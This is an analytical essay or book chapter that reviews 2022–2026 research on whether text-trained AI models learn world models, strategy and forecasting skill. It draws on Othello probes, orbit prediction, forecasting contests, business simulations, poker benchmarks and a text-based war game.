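Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a simple world in which a counter moves along a row of up to five squares. Each token records one move (left, right or stay), and the counter starts at the left end and can't leave the row. After "right, right, left", the counter can move left again, but after "right, right, left, left" it can't, because it is back at the left end. The text never mentions squares, but there are far too many sequences of 100 moves to memorize, so a program that always predicts a legal move must have some internal equivalent of the counter's position.

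Predicting ordinary text can also require inferring information that the text leaves out. In a transcript of haggling over a house, the seller's next reply depends on the lowest price she would accept, which she keeps secret. A model that predicts such replies well must form some estimate of that price from her earlier ones.

The best-known experiment on this kind of generalization used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each just a list of the squares played. They didn't tell it the rules or which squares were adjacent. Its top prediction was illegal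 only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The rate rose only to 0.02%, so the model could not have been repeating games it had seen.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model represents the board internally. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, while a probe on an untrained model was wrong about 26% of the time. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc in the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position,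 compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the model's representation was simpler than the first probes suggested. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and simple arithmetic on that representation is enough to control the moves.

These experiments are old and used a tiny model, but they are enough to refute Ceiling in its first sense. The model acquired something that worked like a picture of the board, although no game record contained one. Ceiling can still be true only if "what text carries" includes whatever a learner can infer from the text, and then the dispute is about how much a learner can infer.

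### Accurate predictions from a wrong model

In the row of five squares, the three middle squares allow the same moves. To predict the next legal move, a program only has to track whether the counter is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It could predict perfectly and still fail on a new question, such as which end the counter is nearer.

Vafa and colleagues built a test for this weakness. They assign a random label of 0 or 1 to every possible state of the world, such as every Othello board, then train the model briefly on a few labelled examples and check how it labels the rest. A model that has learned to rely on the board should give the same label to two different games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. The Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 0 means no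 information and 1 is perfect, while an untrained one scored 0.71. Other network designs gained more from their training, but none came close to using the board consistently.

When Vafa and colleagues trained models to draw the board, the drawings often had errors, but the incorrect board usually allowed the same next moves as the correct one. The models had learned roughly as much about the board as their training task required. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose edits show that a model uses its internal representation of the board to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether models also use that representation to learn something else, and found that they mostly don't.

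Their main experiment was about planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also accounts for much else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then gave it examples of the gravitational force on planets and had it predict the force elsewhere. Newton's law makes force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas that best fitted the model's predictions made no physical sense, and they differed for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance.

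This is a strong reason for caution about using a model's forecasts as evidence of its judgment. A model could accurately predict how a rival government behaves in normal times but be wrong about what drives that behavior, and nobody would notice until the government faced a new kind of situation.

The follow-up paper *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to three design choices, which suggests that it is avoidable. The original model had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it initially treated neighbouring points as unrelated, and its internal map of space was still blurred after training. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With these two changes, a transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent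 positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole path, and it came to represent forces.

The third change worked because a planet's next position depends only on its recent motion. Liu and colleagues say, correctly, that such assumptions require little knowledge of the law the model is meant to discover, but someone still has to know which assumption suits the subject. Limiting a model of diplomacy to recent events in the same way would ruin it, because a government may act on a grievance from forty years ago.

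Unlike these small models, large language models were trained on text that includes Newton's laws, so they can apply a theory that somebody else discovered. This helps a lot in physics, where the textbooks agree, but less in strategy, where the theories contradict each other and the hard part is knowing which one fits.

Current models are also worse at following a chain of consequences than at predicting a single one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of work on how language models represent the world around them, reports that models identify the next state of a computer fairly reliably but do much worse at planning a whole procedure. Compounding errors can explain much of this gap. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time. *World Agent* (2026) asked eight models to keep a simulated world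 running by working out what each event would change. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was worst at checking whether one event could have caused another. A staff officer planning a blockade has to do a great deal of this causal checking, as well as work out what each event would change.

### Can a model contradict what it has read?

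Some management researchers think text-trained models face a more basic limit. In their view, training pulls a model towards what most people have already said, while the best strategies are ones most people think are wrong.

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". McBride reasons that training gives the most weight to the most common patterns, and that the usual methods of choosing the next token discard unlikely ones. An idea that contradicts a consensus is rare in the training data or absent from it, so nothing leads the model to produce it. McBride accepts that models are excellent at summarizing, comparing and recombining what people already know.

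McBride's main example is the first iPhone. In 2006 the industry believed a phone needed physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a stripped-down operating system, a plastic screen and, for an expensive model, a fast 3G connection. Apple went against all five. He argues that a language model trained on everything written by 2006 would have suggested an improved BlackBerry. A user could tell it to reject the conventional wisdom, but would then have to know which parts to reject.

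The last point applies to people too. Most products that defy a consensus fail, and those failures rarely become case studies. Even with the iPhone, Apple wasn't right on every count, since it added 3G a year later. The example shows that a successful strategy can contradict the consensus, but not how to recognize such a strategy beforehand.

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, offer a deeper version of the objection. On the usual account, a rational learner believes things in proportion to the evidence. They call this "data-belief symmetry" and argue that new knowledge often comes from people who break it. Their example is powered flight. In the late nineteenth century, the evidence was against it. The scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest could hardly take off. Lord Kelvin thought heavier-than-air machines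 impossible, and the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. The New York Times estimated that success might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, nine weeks after Samuel Langley's aircraft failed.

Felin and Holweg think the Wrights could ignore all this because they had a theory of what causes flight. The Wrights used that theory to decide what to try, and so produced data that didn't exist before. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can only reflect the data it already has.

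But it can be reasonable to try something that the evidence says will probably fail. If an experiment costs little and success would be worth a fortune, a 5% chance of success is a good reason to try. Wilbur Wright himself told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they kept building gliders. The evidence was also more mixed than LeConte's argument about birds implies, because Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before the one that killed him. Felin and Holweg are right that it matters that the Wrights could test their ideas. The brothers built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of one wing shape after another.

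McBride's argument also has a gap, because what holds for rare words may not hold for rare conclusions. A long proof can reach a conclusion nobody expected through steps that are each ordinary. Reinforcement learning also changes which continuations a model is likely to produce, since it rewards answers for being correct rather than common. And a model can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the right idea, 50,000 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing it at least once, though something must still be able to pick it out from the rest.

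In October 2026, models did what McBride had said they never would. The 3-SAT problem gives a program a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables (for example, "A is true, or B is false, or C is true"), and asks for values that satisfy them all. Each added variable doubles the number of possible combinations, so 100 variables have 2^100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the problem must also grow exponentially, whatever the method, and much work in computer science assumed this was true. An AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the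 core of its own fast algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

Researchers had built on the hypothesis in their published work, but the models disproved it. Text-trained models can therefore reach correct conclusions that their training text contradicts, at least when those conclusions can be checked.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

The condition about checking may matter most. A proof checker can accept or reject a proof in seconds, as many times as needed. During training it supplies the score that reinforcement learning needs, and afterwards it can pick out one good attempt from thousands of bad ones. No such checker exists for a proposal to end a border dispute, so a foreign minister given fifty thousand drafts would still not know which of them, if any, would work.

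In their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study the effects of AI on society, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so they don't think that progress has stopped.

Epoch AI has measured something close to this gap by giving models its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that ordinary benchmarks tend to contain easily graded tasks, and that developers sometimes train for them. Epoch instead graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

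In November, Epoch published results for six models, including their successors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

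The faults Hong found are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. These are roughly the faults McBride would predict, and they concern the part of research that resembles judgment. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias is a problem for training because an obvious way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks is to have a model grade the work, and a grader with this bias would reward the habits that need correcting.

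Epoch's test reflects the work and taste of one small organization, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. A score of 82% also suggests that a good deal of ability carries over to this kind of work. But someone who knew only the benchmark scores would not have expected a 17-point gap between the top two models, or that both would do worse than an ordinary employee.

Novelty seems to be a smaller obstacle than the lack of known correct answers. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal and the rules by acting. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. A model that had learned only to repeat what people have written could not do this. But actions in these environments have immediate, visible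 effects, and nobody is trying to mislead the player.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasts are easier to check than open-ended choices but, unlike proofs, cannot be checked until the outcome is known. Forecasting is also the cleanest test of how a model handles a changing world, provided that the answer did not exist when the model was trained.

That proviso rules out the easiest kind of test, the backtest, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. Suppose that a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about last year. It has read the outcomes of 40 and gives each of those outcomes a probability of 95%. It knows nothing about the other 60 and answers 50%. Each answer gets a Brier score, where lower is better. The scale here is half that of the intelligence tournament, so an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. The 40 known answers score 0.0025 each and the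 other 60 score 0.25 each, for an average of 0.151. This looks like considerable skill, but on next year's questions the same model would answer 50% every time and score 0.25.

Telling the model to ignore outcomes in its training data doesn't reliably help, and other leaks can be harder to spot. A search tool may return a page updated after the event. The wording of a question may reveal the answer, because people tend to ask whether a minister resigned in March when one did. In a simulation of trading in 2023, a model trained on text about Nvidia's rise will pick Nvidia with the benefit of hindsight.

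*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes such a leak in a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the inputs from old records already contained part of the answer.

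ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids the problem by asking only about future events. It regularly issues new questions, drawn from prediction markets or generated from data such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and scores the forecasts as outcomes become known. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, on a scale where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Members of the public did worse than the best models. The superforecasters had answered 200 questions in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, so the institute adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each round's questions. It projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. This projection is weaker evidence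 than a direct contest would be, but the models in the comparison are now far from the best available.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares people and programs on the same questions at the same time. In its contest for the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by around 20 points per question, over about a hundred questions. On the contest's logarithmic scale, this means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. The professionals' lead had grown since late 2024, even though the models had improved. Yet that summer a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a separate open contest of about 60 questions. The two results are compatible, since a team of professionals is much harder to beat than a typical entrant.

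The gap between models and the best human forecasters in 2025 was therefore real but modest, and much smaller than Non-transmission and Ceiling together would suggest. Text seems to contain most of what people use to answer questions like these, which is perhaps unsurprising because superforecasters also work largely from published sources.

A system's forecasts can be fairly accurate on average and still contradict one another. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) examined systems that divide a forecast among several language models. When asked which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor, the models gave the three possible outcomes probabilities of 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. For the number of international health emergencies the World Health Organization would declare in 2026, the three probabilities added up to only 71%. Each probability might look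 reasonable by itself, but an opponent could easily exploit a system that traded on them. In the New York case, the opponent could sell the system a ticket on each outcome for 83, 26 and 24 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if its outcome occurred. The system would spend $1.33 and get back $1 whoever won, so the opponent would profit without knowing anything about New York. Dividing each probability by the total would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the forecasts more accurate.

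Live trading is a harsher test because other participants profit from a trader's mistakes. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money from mid-October to 3 November 2025.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
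| GPT-5 | −63% |

Someone who had simply held bitcoin would have roughly broken even. Four of the six models did far worse than that, which is a poor sign for how they managed risk with borrowed money. The winner's gain is much weaker evidence of skill. If six traders with no skill had independent returns that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the best of them would gain more than 22% about four times out of five. Two and a half weeks is too short to identify a good trader, and the best forecasting models of 2025 could have lost money just as quickly. Estimating that a price has a 55% chance of rising is also a different skill from deciding how much to bet on it.

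### From a forecast to a decision

That difference is greater still when the decision changes the probability. Suppose a neighbouring state has a 20% chance of attacking if a government stays calm but a 50% chance if the government mobilizes, because mobilization would frighten the neighbour into striking first. Suppose also that governments in this position mobilize one time in three. An observer who doesn't know what the government will do should then forecast a 30% chance of attack (two thirds of 20% plus one third of 50%). A model that gives this forecast is perfectly calibrated and would do well on ForecastBench. But the minister needs to know the 20% and the 50%, and a model could get the 30% right from past frequencies without being able to estimate either. Nobody can fully score the minister's choice afterwards, because only the outcome of the chosen option can be observed.

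The right choice also depends on whether the minister, or a company's board, can reverse it. Suppose a new factory has a 60% chance of success, which would earn $100 million, and failure would cost $120 million. Building now is worth $12 million on average. A year-long trial that costs $10 million and shows whether the factory would succeed is worth $50 million, because the company can then avoid building one that would fail. But if the company could sell a failed factory for what it had paid, building at once would be worth $60 million, and the trial would waste $10 million. The forecast is 60% in each case, so a test that scores only the forecast can't show whether an adviser understands that the right choice differs.

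Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, argue that existing benchmarks miss these features. Most benchmarks pose separate questions and score each answer on its own. Strategic decisions come in sequence, each one limits the options for the next, and their results arrive late and depend partly on luck. A model can therefore do very well on such benchmarks without ever having to deal with the consequences of an earlier mistake.

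Allen and McDonald therefore used a simulation from business schools. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Spending on the new technology lowers profits now but may pay off later. Allen and McDonald disguised the names in the simulation, in case the models had read about it, and ran it hundreds of times with 34 models. They combined total profit, total revenue and the new technology's final revenue into one score, and compared it with the past results of 249 MBA students.

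Early models such as GPT-4 did badly, and scores then rose for a while with each generation. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored highest, and it and several other models from around that time beat the students' average. But the newest models in the study, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both those older models and the students, even though they were better at mathematics and code. The newest models made large profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one.

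Allen and McDonald suspect that developers have increasingly optimized models for other kinds of test, at the expense of looking ahead. That would fit Epoch's finding that benchmark scores poorly predict performance on open-ended work, but the simulation can't establish the cause. How the strategies rank also depends on the scoring. A shareholder who wanted cash within eight periods might have preferred GPT-5's strategy to the students'. Allen and McDonald had to decide how much a future market was worth before they could count neglecting it as a mistake.

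## Adapting to an opponent

Unlike a battery market, an enemy or a rival negotiator studies the other side and adapts to ruin its plans. If nothing in a text-trained model's training or use makes up for missing experience, as No Substitute holds, the lack of experience should be most obvious against such opponents.

Contests can test three abilities that people often confuse. The first is playing a strategy good enough to use against anybody. The second is spotting and exploiting a weak opponent's habits. The third is noticing when an opponent is exploiting your own habits, and dropping them. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who throws paper against an opponent who favors rock is using the second ability, but without the third may keep throwing paper long after the opponent has switched to scissors.

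### Poker against a near-perfect program

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and a player can bet up to all of their chips. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and comes close to a strategy that cannot be beaten on average. The models received a written account of the hand so far and had no calculator. A statistical correction for luck made the results about as precise as playing ten times as many hands without it.

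Poker players measure results in big blinds per hundred hands, the big blind being the larger of two compulsory opening bets. A player who folds at every chance loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 75 per hundred hands. The opposing program sometimes folds first, so the actual loss from this strategy was 64.6. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136.2, more than twice as much. GPT-5.3 lost 16, GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4.

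Losing 16 is still a lot, since a strong professional wins only about 5 from ordinary opponents. But Slumbot, the specialised program that won the last annual computer poker championship, in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same opponent. General-purpose models therefore now play roughly as well as the best publicly available poker program of eight years ago.

Some of the remaining loss has little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, and then played the rest of the hand based on that mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as worthless when it held three fours.

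In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to remove such errors without changing the model's weights. They used software that identifies the model's hand and the kind of situation it is in. The software then shows the model a few relevant pieces of advice from a library written by experienced high-stakes players, and rules out actions that the experts consider unreasonable.

| Player | Result alone | Result with the experts' rules |
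|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Rules followed mechanically | | −13.2 |

GPT-5.5 without the rules and the rules without a model each lost 13.2, while GPT-5.5 with the rules lost less than half that. This fits Ryle's point that somebody has to apply a rule well. It also shows that experts' poker knowledge is still useful when written down, although the library doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the software also stopped the models from misreading their cards and making some of their worst bets.

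### Mistakes that cost nothing until somebody notices

GTO Wizard AI plays the same way against everybody, which limits what the benchmark can measure. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money on average against a perfect opponent, such as folding an unbeatable hand. A frequency mistake is using an action from a perfect strategy too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw averages 0 against a random player, so expected-value mistakes are impossible. Always throwing paper is a frequency mistake, but a match against a random player would never reveal it.

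The same thing happens in poker. Suppose the pot holds $100 before the last bet, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one may bet another $100. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff is equally likely to win or lose $100. Bluffing therefore earns nothing on average, the same as giving up, so a player who never bluffs loses nothing. But an opponent who notices will stop calling, and the unbeatable hands will then earn $100 each instead of an average of $150.

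The benchmark counts only expected-value mistakes, but Provost and colleagues think the models are probably very exploitable as well. GPT-5.3 reraised an opening raise only with the very best hands, so an alert opponent could fold to the reraise. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it keeps calling.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) measured frequency mistakes directly, using a game in which two players choose at the same time and both know what every outcome pays. In one version, the model is offered these prizes in imaginary dollars.

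| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | Model $80, opponent $10 | Model $10, opponent $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | Model $10, opponent $20 | Model $20, opponent $10 |

Both players can see that the $80 makes Top attractive. In equilibrium, the model plays Top exactly half the time, because any other frequency would give the opponent a reason to favour one side. The opponent plays Left only one time in eight, which is just rare enough that Top pays no more on average than the alternative.

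All six models Foster tested, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they reasoned before answering. An opponent who expects this will always play Right and earn almost $20 a game instead of the $15 they would earn at equilibrium. The model will get little more than $10 instead of $18.75. People do no better at a single attempt, as 96% chose Top in the 2001 experiment that Foster borrowed the game from.

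Foster also told the models exactly how often to choose each option, so they didn't have to work out a strategy. None could do this reliably, even when shown their earlier choices. Giving them a random number tool largely fixed this, but most models remained exploitable in the game because they still aimed for the wrong frequencies. In a version where both options were equally attractive, the three commercial models picked whichever one the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies.

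When a model is used as an adviser, the most worrying problem is that its copies share the same habits. Foster points out that what an opponent learns against one copy may work against the others. If a foreign ministry relied on a commercial model in negotiations, the other side could test the same model all night for a few dollars, which it could not do with a human diplomat.

### Reading an opponent's habits

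Models are better at exploiting an opponent's habits than at avoiding their own. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares leading models with 411 people who had made 129,087 choices in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Both groups played against 15 programs of varying complexity. The models won more often than the people and could beat more complex programs. In the paper's reconstruction of how each player chose, the models did better because they had a more sophisticated picture of the opponent.

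Everything the models learned about an opponent came from the record in the context window, and they evidently used that record better than most people use what they see. But a program follows the same code from the first round to the last, so it is an easier opponent than a person who realizes what the model is doing and changes strategy.

It is harder to tell how much models adapt in poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 900,000 hands among ten models from late 2025 and earlier. The hands came in blocks of 100, and throughout a block each model could read the full history, including the cards its opponent had held in every earlier hand, which would be very valuable information to real poker players. Every set of cards was dealt twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

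GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per hundred hands and beat all nine opponents. Grok 4 came third with 27.1, but it had a winning record against only three opponents and made much of its profit from heavy wins over weak players. A player good at exploiting opponents' weaknesses would have a record like Grok 4's, but a very aggressive player who never adapts could have the same one, and win rates for whole matches can't distinguish the two. Comparing the first twenty hands of each block with the last twenty, or hiding the history from one of the players, would help distinguish them.

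Notes carried over from earlier encounters have helped little so far. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) let seven models keep notebooks during 20-hand sessions and tested the effect of carrying the notes into the next session. GPT-5.4 gained about 115 chips a session from a starting stack of 1,000, and Kimi K2 lost about 109. With ten sessions for each comparison, either result could easily be luck. Notes can hurt if they describe players who have left the table or changed how they play.

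### A strategy game in text

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a war game that models play entirely through text. It is a richer contest than poker, which has fixed rules and a short list of actions. Each side gathers resources, builds barracks, trains an army and tries to destroy the enemy's command centre on a map of 32 by 32 squares. Most of the map is hidden until scouted, and both players give their orders at the same time. Among the three basic troop types, marauders have the advantage over soldiers, soldiers over strikers, and strikers over marauders.

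In the main tournament, 18 models played 900 games, 100 for each model. Artiles and colleagues also gave nine of the models a 200-question quiz about positions from real games, to check that the models could read the reports they received.

| Model | Quiz answers correct | Games won out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 76 |
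| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97% | 4 |

Differences in how well the models know what is on the map evidently don't explain their tournament results. Haiku took the quiz with extended reasoning and played the tournament without it, but reasoning made little difference to its play in other tests. Similarly, some staff officers can answer every question about the situation map and still lose the battle, and a reading comprehension test would not identify them.

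Astra won with a nearly fixed strategy. In almost every game it opened with marauders and kept up the pressure, and it won all 93 games in which it followed this pattern to the end. The models had no memory of earlier games, so Astra's opponents could not prepare for it, whereas players in a human league would soon have studied its replays.

Astra's four defeats are better evidence of adaptation than its wins. In one, Fable saw a marauder on turn 37 and ordered a striker on turn 38. In another, Fable had built six strikers by turn 50, and Astra had begun adding soldiers to deal with them. Fable noted the change in its written reasoning and ordered marauders on turn 60 to beat the soldiers. Astra later turned to strikers. Each model was countering what the other had just done, which is close to what Maloo said language models cannot do. But a counter also has to be carried out skillfully,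 and Fable lost six other games to the same opening despite building strikers.

Artiles and colleagues also let models play in pairs, and found that the strongest pair, Astra and Fable, did worse when it could talk. With a chat channel, the pair won only 6 of 24 games against another Astra and Fable without one. The two models reported accurately to each other, but they kept agreeing to save for another command centre while their armies fell behind. The researchers replayed three of the lost games and changed only 16 chat messages, so that whenever one model proposed the expansion, its partner objected. The chatting pair won all three replays. Three games is a small sample, but the result suggests that acting on advice because two models agree on it may be risky.

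### Experience put into words

The handbook experiment is the part of TextCraft most relevant to the four premises. A weak model, either Haiku or Luna, played 48 practice games against four simple scripted programs. Its teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the records of those games and wrote a handbook of at most eight pieces of advice, such as when to build a barracks and how many workers to train. The student then played new games with the handbook in its prompt.

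Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5. With its final handbook, it won 11 of 20 games while Sonnet reasoned at length before each move. As a check, teachers wrote six more handbooks, some from the same games and some from new ones. Across all seven handbooks, Haiku won 35 of 70 games. It won none of ten with a handbook that Sol had written from the rules alone.

The handbook based on the rules is sensible and covers everything, but it leaves the decisions to the reader, with advice such as expanding "only when rich and secure". All seven handbooks based on experience prescribe the same plan: six to eight workers, an early barracks and an army of marauders. Experience had shown which of many reasonable plans to commit to, and a couple of pages were then enough to pass that on to a player that had failed to find it alone.

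This counts against Non-transmission, at least for this kind of knowledge. It gives Dependence some support, since somebody had to play the games before anyone could write the useful handbook. But the teacher extracted the lessons only by reading records of other players' games, which the premises say a text-trained model cannot do.

What a student learned depended heavily on its practice opponent. One scripted program built only marauders. Luna lost its first four games against it, learned to build strikers and won the next twenty. With the handbook from those games, Luna won just 23 of 80 games against other language models, which seldom relied on marauders alone. After practising against a program that built only soldiers, it won 63 of 80. Hogarth and his colleagues would call the marauder program a wicked learning environment, because the twenty straight wins were a misleading sign of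 how well Luna would play against other opponents.

No handbook helped Haiku or Luna much against Claude Opus 5. In the main test, Haiku won none of its 80 games against Opus, and Luna won two. In a side experiment, Luna won three out of ten games with the handbook from the program that built only soldiers. Opus usually disrupted the marauder opening, and Haiku then could not respond effectively. Artiles and colleagues conclude that written advice can give a weak model a good plan, but not the skill to change it once an opponent has found a way to counter it.

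The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because Opus is a far better player than Haiku in every respect and often won with a marauder opening of its own, so adaptation may not be the whole explanation. The practice opponents were also simple scripts, so the teacher never saw a strong player counter a good plan halfway through and had little to write down about what to do next. Luna's handbook did contain some conditional advice, to build strikers against marauders and marauders against soldiers, and Luna followed it. A fairer test of whether adaptation can be taught in words would let the students practise against Opus.

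Artiles and colleagues did not test any people, so nobody knows whether a good human player would beat Astra, or how well a beginner with Haiku's handbook could do against Opus. The tournament shows that models differ enormously in their ability to handle an opponent, but not where a general or an experienced gamer would rank among them.

### Opponents who could be partners

In poker and TextCraft, whatever one side gains the other loses. Diplomacy and business are rarely like that, and the usual simple model for them is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the standard scoring, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

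Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile if the players are likely enough to meet again. Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect, then never cooperates again. If a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average, and always cooperating earns an average of 30 points while always defecting earns 14. If the chance of ending is 75%, always cooperating earns an average of 4 points and always defecting earns about 5.3.

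Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied this chance in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments alongside classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Strategies that scored well became more numerous in the next phase. The language models always survived and sometimes spread. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. Anthropic's models retaliated but were quick to forgive. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile conditions, where this was disastrous.

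These small models are now long out of date, so the fact that they behaved differently matters more than how each one behaved. The behaviour of OpenAI's models is what Maloo would expect from training that rewards politeness. Google's models were also trained on text and then tuned further, but they were not too nice.

People may not adapt faster than AI models here either. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that after an opponent switched strategy, AI players took 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4. The test is mild, however, because the opponent doesn't switch again once the player has caught up.

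Persuasion is another contest in which the two sides are not simply enemies, and AI has been compared directly with experienced people at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Canvassers are often turned away, which is the sort of feedback that Maloo says models miss, but the AI still outperformed them.

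The result is somewhat stronger evidence than the email to Priya, since real people were deciding whether to donate real money. But a potential donor isn't trying to take advantage of the person asking. A negotiator has to persuade the other side without revealing how much he would concede. An AI that excels at persuasion might still be bad at concealing what it would accept.

### Learning by playing against oneself

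Maloo's own example, Pluribus, shows how well a program can learn from experience without any text. Its makers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, gave it the rules of poker and let it play against copies of itself, starting from random moves and using no poker books or records of human hands. After eight days on one server it had a basic strategy, which it refined during play by looking a few moves ahead. In 2019 it beat professionals at six-player poker by about 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

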